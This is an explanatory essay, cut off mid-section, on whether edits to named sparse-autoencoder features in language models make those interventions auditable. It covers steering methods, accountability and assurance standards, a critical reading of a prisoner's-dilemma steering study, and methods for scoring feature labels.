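# Do named internal features make AI interventions auditable?

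## Feature edits, audits and the argument for named records

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, computes with long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. Researchers can break these lists into features, which are patterns that tend to appear when the text concerns a particular thing, such as a famous bridge or a mistake in computer code. They give a feature a short label once they think they know what it stands for. They can also change the model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening a feature while the model is running. This is called a feature edit, or steering.

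Edits to named features produce unusually tidy records. An engineer can write "turned up *refusal*" in a log, and a regulator who has never looked inside a neural network will feel that they understand the entry. Whether it should give them any confidence depends partly on how the edit works inside the model and partly on what auditors mean by confidence.

### Activations and sparse autoencoders

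A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for every token, called an activation. An activation can be pictured as an arrow in a space with many dimensions (2,048 in Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google). Each layer adds its output to these numbers, and the running total is called the residual stream. The model predicts the next token from the final total.

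The usual explanation for why people can't simply read a model's activations number by number rests on two hypotheses. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) started from both in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, their study of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space, so many numbers shift together when the concept is present. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model fits in more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles. If both are right, the concepts overlap in the activations and have to be separated. Templeton and colleagues find the theory useful but say that nobody has tested it very much.

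A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that researchers train to do the pulling apart. It has two halves. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a value for every feature in its dictionary, which is the full set of features it has learned. In the version for Claude 3 Sonnet, the value of feature i is

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of learned weights, and the dot product measures how far x points along it. The learned number bᵢ works as a threshold, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

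x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

Each dᵢ is feature i's direction, m is the size of the dictionary, and b is a constant. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can do research with these tools, uses the same decoder equation, so the basic design is still in use.

Training balances keeping the rebuilt x̂ close to x against keeping the feature values small. In practice, the penalty on large values drives most of them to exactly zero. The penalty also counts the length of each feature's direction, because otherwise the network could lower the penalty by shrinking a value and lengthening its direction to match. Other designs reach sparsity differently. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) kept only the 32 largest of 24,576 values and set the rest to zero.

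The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries were far bigger, at roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, meaning they had a value above zero. The rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the real ones. Researchers call the remainder, up to about a third, the reconstruction error, and no feature in the dictionary covers it. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

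This training produces a set of numbered directions, without names. The feature known as "Golden Gate Bridge", for example, is number 31,164,353 in the dictionary of 34 million features. A person or another language model labels a feature afterwards by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly and writing down what they have in common.

### Adding to a feature and fixing its value

The simplest edit adds some of the feature's direction to the activation. Chojnacki (2025), in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, writes it in a form equivalent to

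x′ = x + w·d

where d is the direction and w is the strength. The next layer receives x′ in place of x and carries on as usual. A positive w pushes the activation towards whatever the feature stands for and a negative w pushes it away. With w at zero the model is back at its unsteered baseline. Chojnacki found workable strengths by experiment, separately for each model.

The other common edit, which papers usually call clamping, sets the feature to a fixed value. Templeton and colleagues encoded the activation and split it into the part that the autoencoder could reconstruct and the remaining error. They replaced one feature's value with a constant c, decoded the result, added the unchanged error back and ran the remaining layers. They did this at every token position. The steering experiments in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also encode the activation, change a feature, decode the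 result and restore the error. Without the error, the edit would also remove everything that the autoencoder had failed to capture.

Since the decoder is just a weighted sum, one can work out exactly what fixing a value does to the activation at that layer. Every term cancels apart from the one for the edited feature, and what remains is

x′ = x + (c − fᵢ(x))·dᵢ

So fixing is a kind of adding in which the strength varies from token to token. Suppose a feature has the value 0 on one token and 7 on another. Adding 5 raises the value by 5 on both tokens. Fixing the value at 5 raises it by 5 on the first token and lowers it by 2 on the second. If a log records "strength 5" but not the method, a reader cannot tell which of these happened.

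Papers also use different units, which causes similar trouble. When Templeton and colleagues report a feature at 10, they mean ten times its highest value on the autoencoder's training data, whereas when O'Brien and colleagues report a feature at 12, they mean the value itself. Templeton and colleagues mostly worked between −10 and 10, and found that values around ±100 usually made the model produce nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. Researchers can also fix a value at zero, which removes the feature's contribution and is called ablation. They can even fix it below zero, although the encoder never produces negative values.

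Developers have two older ways to change what a model does. They can change the prompt, which includes the system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's text. They can also retrain the model on new examples, which alters its weights, the learned numbers that stay the same from one conversation to the next. Prompting takes few resources, but Chojnacki points out that prompts are specific to a task, take a lot of trial and error, and must fit within the limited amount of text a model can read. Retraining is more reliable and more general, but it needs a carefully chosen dataset and can make a model lose abilities it had. Chojnacki's main complaint is that both are black-box methods, which give little insight into how the model reaches a decision.

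A feature edit changes neither the words of the prompt nor the weights, and an engineer can switch it off between requests. Prompting, retraining and feature editing also differ in what someone could record about them. For a prompt, the record is the text, which anyone can read. For retraining, it is a dataset and a new set of weights, perhaps billions of numbers, with no list of what changed in terms a person would use. The record of a feature edit fits on one line: the model, the layer, the dictionary, the feature's number and label, the method and the strength.

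### Accountability, audit and assurance

People who want AI systems to be "auditable" usually want somebody to be accountable for them. The word "accountable" has a loose sense and a strict one. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens complained that the loose sense had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". The strict sense he proposed stays close to the word's origin in bookkeeping, which goes back to 1085, when William I demanded that England's property holders give a count of their possessions.

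Bovens defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. All of these parts are necessary. With feature edits, the actor is the company that develops or runs the model, never the model itself, and the forum might be a regulator, a court or an auditor working for a customer. The forum does not need the power to punish. Ombudsmen and many audit chambers can only expose problems and suggest improvements, and they leave it to a parliament to apply pressure. But some kind of consequence must be possible, because this distinguishes accountability from voluntarily providing information.

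On this definition, transparency is therefore not enough for accountability. It gives a forum information to work with, and Bovens counts it as a very important precondition. But a company that publishes every edit it makes, to nobody in particular, has not committed itself to answering anyone's questions about them.

The term "audit" is no better defined. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* notes that "algorithmic audit" has no settled meaning, and that laws and policies use "audit" both for a company's assessment of itself and for a rigorous review by independent people with access to the data. Only the independent kind is of much use to an outsider deciding whether to believe a developer. An audit in this sense is a systematic check of claims about a system against stated criteria, by someone other than the person who makes the claims. Penn Engineering's *Opening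 AI's Black Box* (2026) puts it more simply, saying that the auditor asks whether the records match reality.

An outsider hopes to get assurance from the audit. APESB's *Extract of Standard on Assurance Engagements ASAE 3000* (2014), an Australian text, defines assurance work as gathering sufficient appropriate evidence to reach a conclusion. That conclusion should raise the confidence of intended users, "other than the responsible party", in the result of measuring something against criteria. The phrase about the responsible party matters most here, because a developer may be certain, and right, about the effect of an edit, but a customer or regulator would still have no assurance until someone showed them evidence. The equivalent international standard, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), comes from the IAASB, the board that sets auditing rules for professional accountants. It covers assurance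 on matters other than past financial accounts, which would include a claim about a language model.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of the leading AI companies, sets out a scale of assurance levels. The confidence an audit can support depends heavily on what the auditor can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* (2024) concludes that auditors who can also examine a model's internals can scrutinize it substantially more than those who see only its inputs and outputs. It adds that auditors have to disclose which access they had, because readers need to know this to interpret the results properly.

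### Three jobs for one record

O'Brien and colleagues tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, decline more harmful requests by fixing the value of one internal feature. A log entry for that edit might read "Phi-3 Mini, autoencoder after layer 6, feature 22373, *refusal*, value fixed at 12, set by J. Smith on 4 May." Only the engineer and the date are invented.

Such an entry can trace the change, which means establishing who altered what, and when. If the model starts to misbehave on 5 May, the company can find the edit and undo it, and an investigator can find J. Smith. The number 22373 identifies what was altered, much as a part number does in an aircraft's maintenance log. The label "refusal" isn't needed for this, and the entry would trace the change equally well if the label were in a language that nobody at the company could read.

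The entry can also help to explain why someone made the change. The label matters a great deal here, since "we turned up refusal because users were getting instructions for weapons" gives a reason, while "we set 22373 to 12" only describes the edit. In Bovens's scheme, an actor owes a forum this kind of explanation. The explanation reports what the engineer was trying to do, so it can be honest even if the engineer was mistaken about the model.

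Someone may also offer the entry as assurance that the effect is as claimed. That is much more to expect of one line of text, because the claim is now that the model refuses harmful requests more often than it did and otherwise behaves as before, including on requests no one has tried yet. A hospital buying the system or an official deciding whether to allow it may rely on this claim, though neither was present when J. Smith ran the tests.

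A record's different purposes are easy to confuse because the same line of text seems to serve all of them. A company that can show exactly who changed what has good records, but people can mistake those for good evidence about the model.

### The argument in five premises

The case for treating named records as assurance seldom appears in print as a single argument. Its parts are scattered over technical papers and policy documents, and it is easier to test once they stand together:

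1. The record identifies the exact change that someone made to the model.
2. The label is a true description of what the feature stands for.
3. The feature is one thing, and it stays the same thing.
4. The effect on behaviour follows from the label, and nothing else of importance changes.
5. An outsider can check all of this.

Therefore, the named record gives assurance about the edit.

Premise 1 requires a record of everything a second engineer would need to make the same edit, including the dictionary and the units of the edit's strength. The dictionary must be recorded because feature 22373 in one dictionary is unrelated to feature 22373 in another. Tracing requires only this premise and some way to check it.

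Premise 2 is about meaning, and explanation also depends on it. A label starts as a guess. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) want auditors to work with named features, and they treat every automatic name as a hypothesis. They propose testing each name on examples that weren't used to write it, on prompts that differ in one chosen respect, and by intervening on the feature.

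Premise 3 is about identity. Some features are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Chojnacki warns that editing one may push a model towards a concept nobody intended, and that outside the laboratory people may discover the risk too late. The premise also covers stability. An auditor who looks for "refusal" next year, after the company has updated the model or trained a new autoencoder, needs to find the same thing under that name.

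Premise 4 moves the argument from what a feature responds to to what it does, which is a separate fact. People write labels by looking at input text, but an edit matters for its effect on the output. Templeton and colleagues first ask whether the concept is reliably present when the feature is active, then whether changing the feature produces the relevant behaviour. They note that a feature could, in principle, respond consistently to something and have no function. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) observes that several steering methods assume that input and output match. The last clause of the premise, that nothing else of importance changes, is a claim about side effects. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) looks for ways to predict these beforehand, and reports that engineers tend to learn of them only after making an edit and running it on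 many inputs.

Premise 5 moves from what the developer knows to what an outsider can know. An outsider might need access to the model, the dictionary and the test inputs, which the law may or may not require a company to provide, and the skill to use them.

If all five premises hold, the conclusion follows, but the premises are not fully independent. When a feature represents two things, no short label is likely to be true of it, so if premise 3 fails, premise 2 tends to fail too. Premise 4 can fail even when the first three hold. For example, a feature might respond only to refusals, yet make the model worse at arithmetic when someone intervenes on it. The first four premises could also all be true inside a company whose regulator has no way to check them.

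The premises are also matters of degree. A label may be roughly true, or a side effect may be small enough to ignore. An auditor who was 90% sure of each of the five premises and treated them as independent would be only about 59% sure that all five were true.

### Why the argument attracts people

When Templeton and colleagues fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. A less famous case from the same work is more persuasive. One feature became active on misspelled variable names, division by zero and other faults in program code, but not on spelling mistakes in ordinary English, so the team took it to represent errors in code. When they turned it up on a correct program, the model printed an error message for a fault that did not exist. When they turned it down on a program with a real fault, the model gave the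 output that the program would have produced without the fault. The researchers had chosen their labels by looking at text where a feature was active, but the behaviour still fitted the label when they made edits where the feature was inactive. Results like these encourage people to think of the label as the name of a control.

Later work examines behaviour of more concern to regulators. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studies models that become broadly harmful after retraining on a narrow task. It reports that turning certain features up or down amplified or inhibited high-level behaviours. Chojnacki used a feature for good-faith negotiation to make an artificial agent more cooperative in a simple game.

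Another argument for named features is that the alternatives are weak. An auditor who can only watch a model's answers cannot ask every possible question, and a human reader learns nothing from looking at a new set of weights. A named feature seems to describe what is happening inside the model in plain words. The policy group ARI (2025) suggests that if people could understand what goes on inside the most powerful models, they could audit and debug them.

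Each new model currently needs a new autoencoder and another round of labelling. To reduce this work, Wu and Che propose training one dictionary on a panel of models, labelling and checking its features once, and then attaching each new model by fitting only a decoder. Their test pool was five open models from different developers, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They aim to let auditors compare models on a common set of coordinates. If this worked at scale, a regulator could learn one vocabulary and use it to read the records of many companies.

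*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) takes the idea furthest. This research agenda describes a system in which experts in other fields question a model about its behaviour, receive explanations in familiar terms, and order targeted corrections without needing to understand how AI works internally. A doctor who noticed that a medical chatbot was too reassuring about chest pain could ask for less reassurance. Named features are an obvious candidate for the controls in such a system, because the doctor could use the name while the software handled the 2,048 numbers.

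## A worked case: the "good-faith negotiation" feature

Chojnacki's experiment is a good test of the argument because the feature has an attractive name and the behaviour matters to regulators. Chojnacki reports in the abstract that steering with the good-faith negotiation feature lowers an AI agent's average probability of defection by 28 percentage points. A compliance officer could copy that sentence into a log almost unchanged, but an auditor who checked it against the rest of the paper would find problems with the number, the direction and the name.

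### The game and the search

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the iterated version, they play several rounds and can react to earlier moves.

Chojnacki presented the game as an investment choice. If both partners pick "project green", each earns $5. If both pick "project blue", each earns $3. If they pick differently, the one who picked blue earns $7 and the other gets nothing. Green is therefore cooperation and blue is defection, though neither word appears in the prompt.

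The prompt listed the results of three earlier rounds and broke off in the fourth, just after the word "project", so the next token was the model's move. Each round has four possible outcomes, so there are 4³ = 64 possible histories. Chojnacki ran all of them and averaged the probability that the model assigned to "blue". Reading the probability directly avoids the random variation of sampled moves, which had been a problem in a preliminary study with a larger model, Mixtral 8x7B. Against a partner who always cooperated, that model defected about 20% of the time in some games and about 80% in others, even though the prompt was identical and its choice of words was only slightly random.

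The main search covered Gemma-2B, its successor Gemma 2 2B, and Meta's Llama-3-8B. Gemma-2B's dictionary had 16,384 features, and Chojnacki kept the 2,339 that were active on at least one token of the prompt. Steering each of these up and down on all 64 histories took almost 300,000 runs. To check that the model was still playing the game, Chojnacki counted a steering strength as workable only if "green" and "blue" together still had nearly all the probability. Even slight steering with an unrelated feature could make the model answer with a word unrelated to either project.

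Chojnacki found feature 30695 in Llama-3-8B the most promising for aligning future AI. It seemed to have a single meaning related to human morals, and its effect was large and in the expected direction. Defection also changed almost steadily with steering strength in every history, which is an advantage in a control. A feature for "sacrifice" in Gemma-2B had a bigger effect on average but was generally less regular. Chojnacki suggests that steering with feature 30695 may also work outside the game, but the experiment did not test this.

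### Where the 28 points come from

Chojnacki measured each feature's effect by comparing two edited versions of the model:

δ = P(blue, feature added) − P(blue, feature subtracted)

In the main text, Llama-3-8B defects 47% of the time with feature 30695 added and 75% with it subtracted, so δ is −28 points. Both probabilities are averages over the 64 histories.

Both numbers come from steered runs. Chojnacki puts Llama's unsteered defection rate at 70%, so adding the feature lowered defection by about 23 points. The other 5 points come from steering the model the opposite way, which someone who wanted cooperation would have no reason to do. Most readers would take "lowers by 28 points" to mean compared with the unsteered model.

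A drop of 23 points is still substantial, so the finding still holds after this correction. But the same way of counting can overstate an effect by much more. For another Llama feature, labelled "environment", the gap between the two steered conditions is 53 points, and only 28 of those are a reduction from the baseline.

The average also gives each of the 64 histories equal weight, though real partners would produce some far more often than others. A company whose agent mostly deals with cooperative partners would care about the histories with little defection, and it could learn little about those from the average. Chojnacki plots the histories separately in the appendix, against the strength of the edit. But the table of results has no column for strength, so anyone trying to reproduce the 47% would have to work out the setting from a graph.

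### Two opposite accounts of the same edit

The appendix contradicts the main text on whether adding feature 30695 raises or lowers defection. In the appendix table, Llama defects 75% of the time with the feature added and 47% with it subtracted. The notes below the table repeat these reversed figures and describe the effect as one that "aligns with our intuition".

According to the appendix's figures, adding good faith makes the model defect slightly more often than with no edit. An engineer who wanted cooperation would use a positive strength after reading the main text and a negative one after reading the appendix. If they wrongly chose the positive strength, the log would record "good faith, increased" while defection rose by 5 points.

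The main text is probably right, since it fits both the abstract and the remark about intuition, but this is a guess and provides little assurance. The "trust" feature in Gemma-2B has the same problem, with 47% and 50% in the main text and the two numbers swapped in the table. The figures for "sacrifice" agree throughout, so a copying error seems to have affected only some rows. At least one probability also differs by a factor of a hundred, appearing as 0.04 in the table and 0.04% in the notes.

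A reader could settle the matter by experiment. Chojnacki published the feature numbers, the wording of the prompts and links to the dictionaries, and cited the exact revision of the Llama dictionary. Anyone can download that dictionary, which Han (2024) describes in *Llama-3-8B SAEs (layer 25, Post-MLP Residual Stream)* as having 65,536 features learned from 500 million tokens of web text. Running the 64 histories once in each direction would take 128 predictions of a single token. The paper deserves credit for publishing these details, because with only a label and a headline number, nobody outside could have noticed that the sign was in doubt or that the 28 points had the wrong baseline.

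### What "good faith" refers to

Chojnacki calls feature 30695 "good-faith negotiation" in the abstract, "good faith/bad faith" in the main text and "Good/Bad Faith" in the appendix table. Good-faith negotiation is an attitude that an agent could have more or less of, but the other two labels describe a topic that includes both good and bad faith, so turning up the feature could mean more honesty, more dishonesty or just more talk about either. The label therefore can't help a reader decide which of the two sets of figures is correct.

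Neuronpedia, a public website for looking up features, has another label for it, written by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model: "terms related to the concepts of good and bad faith in negotiations or agreements". That label makes the feature sound like it is about vocabulary. The site also lists the words that the feature most directly makes more likely, including "taste", "standing", "faith", "conscience" and "stead". These all follow "good" in stock English phrases, such as "good taste" or "stood her in good stead". The words it makes less likely include "good" itself.

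This list fits a feature that helps the model finish a phrase beginning with "good" at least as well as it fits a feature for honest dealing. The list is only a hint, because it leaves out whatever the layers after layer 25 do with the feature. But someone who had read only the label "good-faith negotiation" would not have thought to ask whether the feature helps finish a phrase.

Chojnacki also reports that the feature appears in both religious and business contexts, but still classes it as having one meaning. The evidence is the text that activates it most strongly and a histogram of its values, which has a separate cluster at the high end. Another reader could reasonably see two meanings of "faith", and a histogram alone isn't enough to establish whether a feature has one meaning.

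### Features with less suitable names

If the name "good faith" explains the effect, features with irrelevant names should mostly have smaller effects, and other features with relevant names should have similar ones. Chojnacki's results for other features don't fit this prediction well. The table uses the main text's figures where the paper's figures are inconsistent.

| Label | Model | Defection, unsteered | Feature added | Feature subtracted | Gap in points |
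|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good/bad faith | Llama-3-8B | 70% | 47% | 75% | 28 |
| Environment | Llama-3-8B | 70% | 42% | 95% | 53 |
| Environment | Gemma 2 2B | 55% | 34% | 84% | 50 |
| Trust | Gemma-2B | 55% | 47% | 50% | 3 |
| Sacrifice | Gemma-2B | 55% | 22% | 69% | 47 |
| Green | Gemma-2B | 55% | 23% | 95% | 72 |

Steering the "trust" feature barely changed anything, although it should have been an excellent candidate. Chojnacki was looking for features about concepts that matter to people in this game and gave trust as the example. The feature responded largely to mentions of trust and appeared to have a single meaning. Chojnacki points out that it was not active on the prompt. That may be part of the reason, but steering can work on an inactive feature, since the code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet produced the expected behaviour on programs where it had been inactive.

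The "environment" feature is a more awkward case because it lowered Llama's defection further than good faith did, and worked in two families of models, although nothing in the game concerns the environment. Chojnacki lists it among the unexpected concepts. The cooperative option is called "project green", so adding "environment" may only make the word "green" more likely, without changing how the model deals with a partner. Chojnacki included the features for "green" and "blue" as a sanity check because they should affect the answer in this way.

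Cooperation was green throughout Chojnacki's prompts, so the results don't show whether the "environment" feature changed the model's strategy or only its preference for the word "green". Swapping the colours would help to separate these explanations. If the feature really made the model cooperative, the model should then favour blue. The same doubt applies to the good-faith feature, although its verbal link to "green" is less obvious.

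Chojnacki classes "sacrifice" as polysemantic because it responds to descriptions of sacrifice, hope and victims and also to sentences opposing violence. Adding it still cut Gemma-2B's defection by about 33 points, while "trust", which had a clean meaning, had little effect. A feature can therefore strongly affect behavior without having a clean meaning.

Selection is also a problem. When a researcher tries thousands of features, some will change the result a great deal whatever they are called, and some of those will happen to have names that suit the task. Chojnacki found several features that shifted the choice by more than 60 points. A name that seems to explain a result after such a search is much weaker evidence than one that predicted it. The closest this experiment came to predicting a result from a name was with "trust", and that prediction failed.

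### Risk and altruism in a larger model

These were small models, and labels might be more reliable in a bigger one. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) tried feature edits on Llama-3.3-70B, which is almost nine times the size of Chojnacki's largest steered model. They want to give simulated people adjustable traits for social science research.

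Their dictionary came from an autoencoder that the interpretability company Goodfire released for layer 50 of this model. It has 65,536 features, which Claude labeled. According to Fan and colleagues, Goodfire left out 3.5% of the features as socially harmful. That is sensible for a public product, but an auditor may be looking for those features.

In the lottery game, the model chose between a guaranteed 50 tokens of play money and a coin flip that paid either nothing or a larger prize. A player who cared only about the average payout would switch to the gamble once the prize passed 100. The researchers read feature labels and example passages and picked two features: "Willing to take risks or make sacrifices for a goal" and "Executing potentially risky operations that require caution". The second label could describe a reckless agent or a careful one. They raised both features together.

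With no edit, the model switched at a prize of about 125, so it was somewhat cautious. With the features at strengths of 0.6 and 0.4 it began switching at about 75, and with 0.7 and 0.5 at about 65 to 70. The edit did roughly what its labels suggest, and more strength had more effect. With a prompt describing the agent as someone who slightly likes to take risks, the model switched at a prize of only 20, where the gamble is a very bad bet. A prompt with the wording "barely risky" had no effect. Fan and colleagues see finer control as the main advantage of steering, because changing the features' strengths shifted the model's behavior more gradually than changing the prompt did.

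They also tested a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to tell apart the activations that precede risky and safe choices. The direction it learns can steer the model as a feature does. By adjusting the strength, they could put the switching point almost anywhere between 30 and 200 tokens, missing their target by about 2 tokens on average. The probe's name is also better grounded than a feature's label, because the researchers trained the probe to detect risk-taking, whereas a feature's label is someone's interpretation afterwards.

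The comparison with more elaborate prompts is harder to interpret because the team ran those tests in a different setup. They used their own copy of the model, at a higher numerical precision than hosted services use, and let it answer in free text. Without any steering, this moved the switching point from 125 tokens to around 100, nearly half the shift that steering achieved. When the team added six worked examples to the prompt, the switching point stayed between 97 and 101, however many of them showed a risky choice. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the model more cautious, with a switch at about 140.

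In the ultimatum game, someone has 100 tokens and offers the model a share. If the model refuses, both get nothing. Fan and colleagues raised one feature, "Altruistic and selfless behavior or intentions". They plot its effect without stating a threshold in the text, but they give thresholds for the alternatives. The unsteered model began accepting offers above 30 tokens, and a prompt asking for altruism lowered this threshold to 10. Worked examples moved it smoothly between about 40 and 10, so prompts could also adjust the behavior gradually. Probes set the threshold between 30 and 60.

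Accepting a low offer is a doubtful sign of altruism. It leaves more for the other player, but a perfectly selfish player would also accept 10 tokens, since the alternative is nothing. If the feature did make the model accept worse offers, the result would fit the label "greedy" as well as it fits the feature's current label.

Fan and colleagues offer another kind of evidence that steering changes the mechanism behind the behaviour: the features they raised were not among the ten most active in the unsteered model but ranked at the top after the edit. The rise mostly shows that the team gave those features high values. The low ranking beforehand is more informative, because it suggests that the edit may have introduced an influence that played little part in the model's ordinary choices.

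The labels did worst on creativity. The researchers raised three features, one of them for "thinking outside the box", and asked the model for uses for a brick. Five other AI models scored the answers from 1 to 10 and were not told which came from the steered model. The average score was 0.23 below the baseline on this task and 0.45 above it on a second task, improving a stapler. Asking the model to reason first raised its score on the brick task by 1.52.

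Fan and colleagues keep better records than most. For each steered run they save the feature identifiers and weights, the prompts, the answers and the most active features, so another researcher could see exactly which settings they used. That researcher still could not tell whether the feature for willingness to take risks or the one for "risky operations that require caution" had changed the model's bets, because the reported lottery runs always raised both together.

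## Whether a label says what its feature stands for

Language models usually write feature labels, because a dictionary can hold millions of features. Claude wrote the labels that Fan and colleagues searched, and GPT-4o-mini wrote Neuronpedia's label about good and bad faith. Premise 2 requires labels like these to be true. Researchers can check this in several ways, but a label that passes one check often fails another.

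### How a model writes a label and how researchers score it

To label a feature, researchers run the language model over a large body of text and record the feature's value on every token. They take the passages with the highest values, mark the words where the feature was most active, and ask a second model, the explainer, what these words have in common. The answer becomes the label. Researchers usually give the explainer very little text. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) used the top five sentences for each feature, to match existing methods.

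Researchers then score the label on other text. In a method called simulation, a model reads the label and a passage and guesses the feature's value on each token. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the real values:

r = Σ(a − ā)(g − ḡ) / √[Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(g − ḡ)²]

Here a is the real value on a token, g is the guess, ā and ḡ are their averages, and the sums run over all the tokens. A score of 1 means the guesses rise and fall exactly in step with the real values, and 0 means they are no help. In a simpler method called detection, the model only decides whether a passage contains what the label describes. In another, called fuzzing, it decides whether the marked words in a passage fit the label.

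Suppose a feature is labelled "apologies". An auditor might want to know whether it is active only on apologies, which they can check by counting how many of the texts that activate it contain one. They might also want to know whether it is active on all apologies, which they can check by counting how many apologies activate it. And they will probably want to know whether changing the feature changes how much the model apologises. To find that out, someone has to edit the feature and look at the output, because counting isn't enough.

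If an apology feature is also active on other things, switching it off will disturb text that has no apology in it. If it misses half of all apologies, switching it off won't change how the model handles those. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, makes a similar distinction for sentiment. A feature may predict whether a text is positive, be useful for making the model more positive, or play a part in the model's own judgement of sentiment, and each claim needs its own test.

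### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Researchers run a model over 100,000 passages, of which 380 contain an apology. One feature is active on 1,000 passages:

| Strength of activation | Passages | Average value | Passages with an apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 20 | 9 | 20 |
| Middling | 180 | 5 | 90 |
| Weakest | 800 | 1 | 80 |

The explainer sees ten of the strongest passages and answers "apologies", which is correct for all ten. To score the label, the researchers take the other ten strongest passages and add ten random ones where the feature is inactive. The label fits all ten strong passages, and there is about a 2% chance that any of the random ones contains an apology, so the label will almost certainly get full marks on passages the explainer never saw.

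Across all 1,000 active passages, however, only 190 contain an apology. The rest might be condolences, bad news or sentences beginning with "unfortunately". The feature is also inactive on half of the 380 apologies. Even if each passage is weighted by the feature's value, so that weak activations count less, apologies make up only 38% of the total.

If an engineer fixed this feature at zero and logged "apologies, off", the edit would change the model's activations on 810 passages that contain no apology and have no effect on 190 passages that do. Among the passages where the feature is active, the label accurately describes the 2% with the strongest activation.

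### Labels for neurons in GPT-2

The best-known early attempt at mass labelling labelled single neurons, which are individual numbers inside the model, instead of features from a sparse autoencoder. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write and score a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. OpenAI, which published the work, reported that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly and that GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did. More than 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI found that most of these neurons weren't very interesting.

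OpenAI also warned that the labels covered only what a neuron responds to. A neuron that is active on full stops would get the same label whether it was preparing the model to write a capital letter or counting sentences.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the labels that had scored 0.8 or more. For each label, they generated 20 words or phrases that fitted it, put them into sentences, and checked whether the neuron responded. They also searched a large body of text for other things that activated the neuron. On average, the neuron was active on 64% of the examples that fitted its label (precision), and the label covered 50% of the examples that activated the neuron (recall). One neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

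These labels scored 0.56 on a measure that combines the two percentages, while labels assigned to neurons at random scored zero. But GPT-4's own scores did not predict which labels were good. Their correlation with the new measure was −0.1, partly because every label in the sample already had a high score from GPT-4, which left little variation to correlate with.

Huang and colleagues trace the gap to how the scoring passages were chosen. GPT-4 scored each neuron's label on ten passages, five that activated the neuron most strongly and five chosen at random. If a neuron is active only on "2000" but its label is "2000 and 2001", half of the label is wrong. Random passages rarely mention 2001, though, so the label will usually get a perfect score.

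They also tested whether labels could locate the neurons that matter for a task. For example, if a set of neurons represents the year in the prompt "The year after 2023 is", giving those neurons the values they have when the year is 2000 should make the model answer 2001. On most tasks, choosing neurons by label worked about as well as choosing them at random. Choosing neurons whose activity correlated with the relevant words worked far better, so the model did have neurons worth editing, but the labels didn't help much in finding them.

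GPT-2 is very old, and single neurons tend to respond to more unrelated things than features do, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold for current dictionaries. The problem with scoring passages remains, though. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 autoencoder features. The software had cropped most of the active passages so that the token with the strongest activation was exactly in the middle. Chen wrote a rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked. It scored 0.979, where 0.5 is chance, while the language models that had read the labels scored 0.838.

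The runs didn't store which tokens were marked, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks, and under a less favourable assumption the rule's score falls to 0.880. There is also no evidence that the language models were using the shortcut, and they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. Still, a score of 0.838 seems less impressive when a rule that uses no information about the feature can score higher. Chen recommends publishing the best label-free score next to every label's score.

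Chen then cut ordinary text at random points, which removes the shortcut, and used simulation to score labels for 49 features. The real labels reached a correlation of 0.331, compared with 0.013 for shuffled labels. This is good evidence that labels carry information but leave most of a feature's behaviour unexplained. Chen also cites van der Ben and colleagues (2026), who found that settings such as the choice of text affected label scores more than the autoencoder's design. Two companies could therefore report different scores for equally good labels.

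### Four scores in place of one

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, split the single score into four, each running from 0 to 1:

- **Clarity:** a model writes new texts from the label alone. The score is high if these activate the feature more than ordinary text does.
- **Responsiveness:** a model rates real passages for whether they contain the concept. The score is high if passages with the concept have higher values than passages without it.
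- **Purity:** this uses the same ratings, but the score drops when passages without the concept also activate the feature strongly.
- **Faithfulness:** the researchers edit the feature at several strengths, let the model continue random passages, and count how often the concept turns up.

The formula for faithfulness is

(R − R₀) / (1 − R₀)

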